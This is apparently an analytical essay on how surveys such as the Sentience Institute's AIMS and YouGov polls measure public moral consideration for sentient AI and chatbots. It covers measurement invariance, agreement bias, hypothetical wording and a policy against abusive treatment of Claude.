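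The researchers attribute the fall to people feeling threatened. Americans were significantly more worried about AI in 2026 than in 2021, and Pauketat says in the Sentience Institute's announcement that people react against including sentient AIs "as if they were already here". This is plausible, but the two trends could coincide without one causing the other. A better test would use individual respondents' answers. If threat explains the fall, people who feel more threatened should be less likely in every wave to agree with the statement about respect, and people who feel equally threatened should give similar answers in 2021 and 2026.

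People who support restricting AI do not necessarily care less about it. In 2026, 69% supported a ban on creating sentient AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose call for a moratorium partly inspired the caution items, wants to prevent artificial suffering, while others want a ban because they fear for humans. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between caution and moral consideration for sentient AIs, as we would expect if supporters of a ban were a mixture of the two. Similarly, 85% said in 2026 that AI should be subservient to humans, and 64% said that sentient AIs deserve respect. If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least about half must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because people can respect those who work for them.

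Another possibility is that people who used to have no opinion have formed a negative one. Suppose that in 2021, out of every 100 people, 62 agreed about respect, 21 disagreed and 17 had no opinion. Agreement among those with an opinion was 62/83, or 75%. If by 2026 all but 5 had made up their minds, and the 12 who had newly formed an opinion all disagreed, agreement would be 62/95, or 65%, although nobody who used to agree had changed their mind. Public opinion would have become less favourable, but it would be wrong to say that people cared less than before. Each wave of AIMS has different respondents, so researchers can't follow individuals from no opinion to disagreement, but they can easily check whether the share with no opinion has shrunk.

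### Measurement invariance

All these explanations assume that the statement meant the same thing to people in 2021 and 2026. Suppose a man somewhat agreed in both years that sentient AIs deserve respect, but in 2021 he was picturing a film android that had a face and begged for its life, and in 2026 he was picturing the chatbot that drafts his emails. If he would have refused the chatbot any respect in 2021, he has become more generous even though his answer is the same.

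Agreement can also fall without anyone's attitude changing. Suppose that in both 2021 and 2026, 80% of people would agree if they pictured a film android and 60% would agree if they pictured a chatbot. If three-quarters pictured the android in 2021, agreement would be .75 × 80 + .25 × 60, or 75%. If only a fifth did so in 2026, it would be .20 × 80 + .80 × 60, or 64%. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the whole 11-point fall. A 20-point difference between two machines is plausible, given how much scores varied between products in the experiments with different descriptions.

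Some evidence suggests that people in 2021 relied on stories about AI. Exposure to stories and information about AI predicted five of the six indices of moral consideration, while owning a robot or an AI device did not significantly predict moral consideration. But the exposure measure averaged how often people read or watched such material with how often they interacted with AI, so the result does not separate stories from experience as clearly as Pauketat and colleagues suggest.

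A scale has measurement invariance if people with the same attitude give the same answers, on average, whichever group or year they belong to. In the simplest model,

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

where the intercept is the expected answer of someone whose attitude is at zero on the scale. Researchers test invariance by fitting this model to all the waves at once. They begin by checking that the same items form the same factor in every wave. Next they force each item to have the same loading in every wave, and finally the same intercept. If the fit becomes much worse at either step, the items have changed their relation to the attitude. A comparison of averages needs equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. Otherwise an item can become harder to agree with while the attitude stays the same.

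Requiring each of the six treatment items to have the same loading in all five waves removes 20 free parameters, and requiring the same intercepts removes another 20. If the scale is invariant, χ² should rise by about 20 at each step, and by more than 31 only 5% of the time. With nearly 6,000 respondents in total, even a trivial difference between waves could push the rise above 31, so researchers would also check how much the RMSEA worsens.

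If people now picture chatbots rather than film androids, agreement that "physically damaging" a sentient AI is wrong should have fallen more than agreement that re-programming one is wrong, because a chatbot has no body. The test would detect this as a change in the intercept of the physical damage item. Researchers could then let that intercept vary and compare the waves on the other items.

However, the test detects only uneven changes. If picturing a chatbot lowers all six answers by the same amount, the model will fit perfectly and the fall will look like a change in attitude. To rule this out, researchers need answers about a machine that has not changed. The AIMS answers about "machine-like cleaning robots" could serve, because that phrase probably brought much the same thing to mind in 2026 as in 2021. If concern for cleaning robots fell along with respect for sentient AIs, attitudes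 have probably hardened, but if it held steady, a change in what people picture becomes more likely. Researchers could also ask respondents which machine they had in mind.

Pauketat and colleagues could not test invariance over time because they had only one wave. In its 2026 announcement, the Sentience Institute compares the waves percentage by percentage and does not mention such a test. The institute shares its data and code, so outsiders can run one. Testing all five waves would clarify what the 11-point fall means more than asking the same questions in another wave would.

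### Agreement bias

People who tend to agree with most statements can also distort AIMS scores, because agreeing with any item in the treatment, activism or malevolence indices counts as more moral consideration. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge this risk in a survey entirely about AI, and add that words like "torture" and "respect" may make people more likely to give the socially approved answer.

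If a share *a* of respondents agree with everything and a share *p* of the others really agree, the observed agreement is a + (1 − a)·p. If *a* were 15%, the 51% support for welfare standards observed in 2026 would correspond to real support of (51 − 15) / 85, or 42%. Small majorities on agreement items are therefore poor evidence of what most people want.

Agreement bias does not explain the fall in respect for AI. If real opinion had not changed, 31% of respondents would have had to agree with every statement in 2021, and no one could have done so in 2026. But only about a quarter agreed in 2021 that AI welfare was among the most important social issues, so no more than that could have agreed with everything. A general decline in agreeing would also have lowered agreement with the statements about threat, but that agreement rose.

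The bias may also inflate the correlations between concern for AI and concern for animals and the environment. In 2021 the indices for all three correlated positively, which Pauketat and colleagues read as a possible sign that moral consideration spreads from one kind of entity to another. But the items on animals and the environment have the same wording and format as two of the items on AI, so people who agree with everything would produce positive correlations too. The bias less easily explains why vegans gave AI more consideration, since respondents did not report their diet by agreeing with a statement.

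The usual way to measure the bias toward agreeing is to reverse the statement for a random half of the sample, so that half the people read that torturing a sentient AI is wrong and the rest read that it is acceptable. The AIMS statement "Humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want to" already provides a rough check. Someone who agrees with it and also agrees that sentient AIs deserve respect may be agreeing out of habit. But the statement does not mention sentience, so they may instead believe that people can use a machine however they like until it can feel.

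### Statements about AIs that may not exist

Pauketat and colleagues wrote about "sentient robots/AIs" rather than saying "if robots or AIs became sentient", because they thought the meaning of a hypothetical would vary more between people and over time. For respondents who think no AI is sentient, however, the two wordings differ little, since both describe something they believe does not exist. These respondents may agree in principle, disagree because the idea seems silly, or choose "no opinion", but none of these answers is about any machine they have encountered.

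The 64% who agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect can't be assumed to think the same of chatbots. Their view gives them a reason to respect a current AI only if they think it is, or might be, sentient. Only 17% of respondents think that some current AIs are sentient. The share who hold both beliefs could be anywhere from zero to 17%, because everyone in that 17% could be among the 36% who did not agree about respect. The many who are unsure whether current AIs are sentient might also favour respect as a precaution, but the AIMS item on respect doesn't measure this.

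The condition may not hold belief in sentience constant. In the experiments on digital humans, people who were told that a digital human can suffer as much as anyone else only partly believed it. If respondents in 2026 found sentient AI less believable than respondents in 2021 did, their doubt could lower their support even though the statement presupposes sentience.

Small differences in wording also changed the answers about whether sentient AI is possible. When asked in the 2021 survey whether robots or AIs could ever be sentient, people were split between "yes", "no" and "not sure". But when asked how likely sentient AIs were within the next 100 years, most people thought them likely. Some people who were unsure whether sentient AI could ever exist apparently also expected it within a century.

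### Questions about chatbots in use

Questions about chatbots that people already use avoid the problem of asking about machines that may not exist. In April 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans whether users should show chatbots everyday courtesies, such as saying please. On 12 October 2026, YouGov asked whether people support or oppose AI chatbot companies "banning users from sustained abusive or cruel behaviour ..." (*Do you support or oppose AI chatbot companies banning users*, 2026).

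The later question almost certainly refers to a rule announced four days earlier by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) lists abusive behaviour towards its models as one subject of the new policy, which took effect on 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the rule prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". It is meant for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose, and exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in creative work and the testing of models. Anthropic enforces it mainly by having Claude end the conversation. Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users.

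YouGov's question differs from the rule in ways that could affect the answers. It leaves out "needless", so respondents might oppose the ban thinking it would stop novelists or safety testers from doing their work. "Banning users from" cruel behaviour strictly means prohibiting the behaviour, but someone reading quickly could take it to mean closing users' accounts. People who are happy for a chatbot to end an abusive conversation might think it excessive to take away a paying customer's access.

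The table compares these questions with three from AIMS.

| Question | Machine | Described as able to feel? | Another reason for a favourable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS: sentient AIs deserve respect | Any sentient AI | Yes | "Respect" sounds good |
| AIMS: sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain | Any sentient AI | Yes | Disgust at sadists |
| AIMS: moral concern for "AI personal assistants" | A familiar kind | No | Wanting to seem caring |
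| YouGov: politeness to chatbots | Chatbots in use | No | Good manners |
| YouGov: a ban on cruelty to chatbots | Chatbots in use | No | Disapproval of cruelty as a habit |

YouGov's question about a ban has an advantage over the AIMS statements because it offers "support" and "oppose" as equal alternatives, so people who tend to agree have no statement to agree with. It also concerns something users do. But it does not measure whether people think cruelty wrongs the chatbot, since they can want to forbid cruelty because of what it does to the person who practises it. Immanuel Kant argued that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard in dealing with people. Similarly, a parent who thinks chatbots feel nothing could support the ban because she does not want her son to practise abuse.

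The word "sustained" makes this reading more likely, because even a single insult would be bad for a chatbot if insults hurt it, but one insult doesn't form a habit. Other supporters may think a company can set whatever terms it likes for its own product.

A respondent can also oppose the rule and still care about chatbots. To enforce it, a company would have to detect abuse in private conversations, and she may dislike being monitored more than she dislikes cruelty. She may also doubt that a company can tell cruelty from dark fiction. A high or low figure on this question is therefore weak evidence of how much moral consideration people give the chatbots they use.

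An experiment within the poll could separate concern for the chatbot from concern about habits. Some respondents, chosen at random, would read the question as it stands, and the others would first read that the chatbot certainly cannot feel anything. The experiments with the office assistant Corion showed that people accept such statements fairly readily. If support for the ban fell from 60% in the first group to 54% in the second, only about 6 points of it would depend on the possibility that cruelty hurts the chatbot, whereas if it fell to 20%, about 40 points would.
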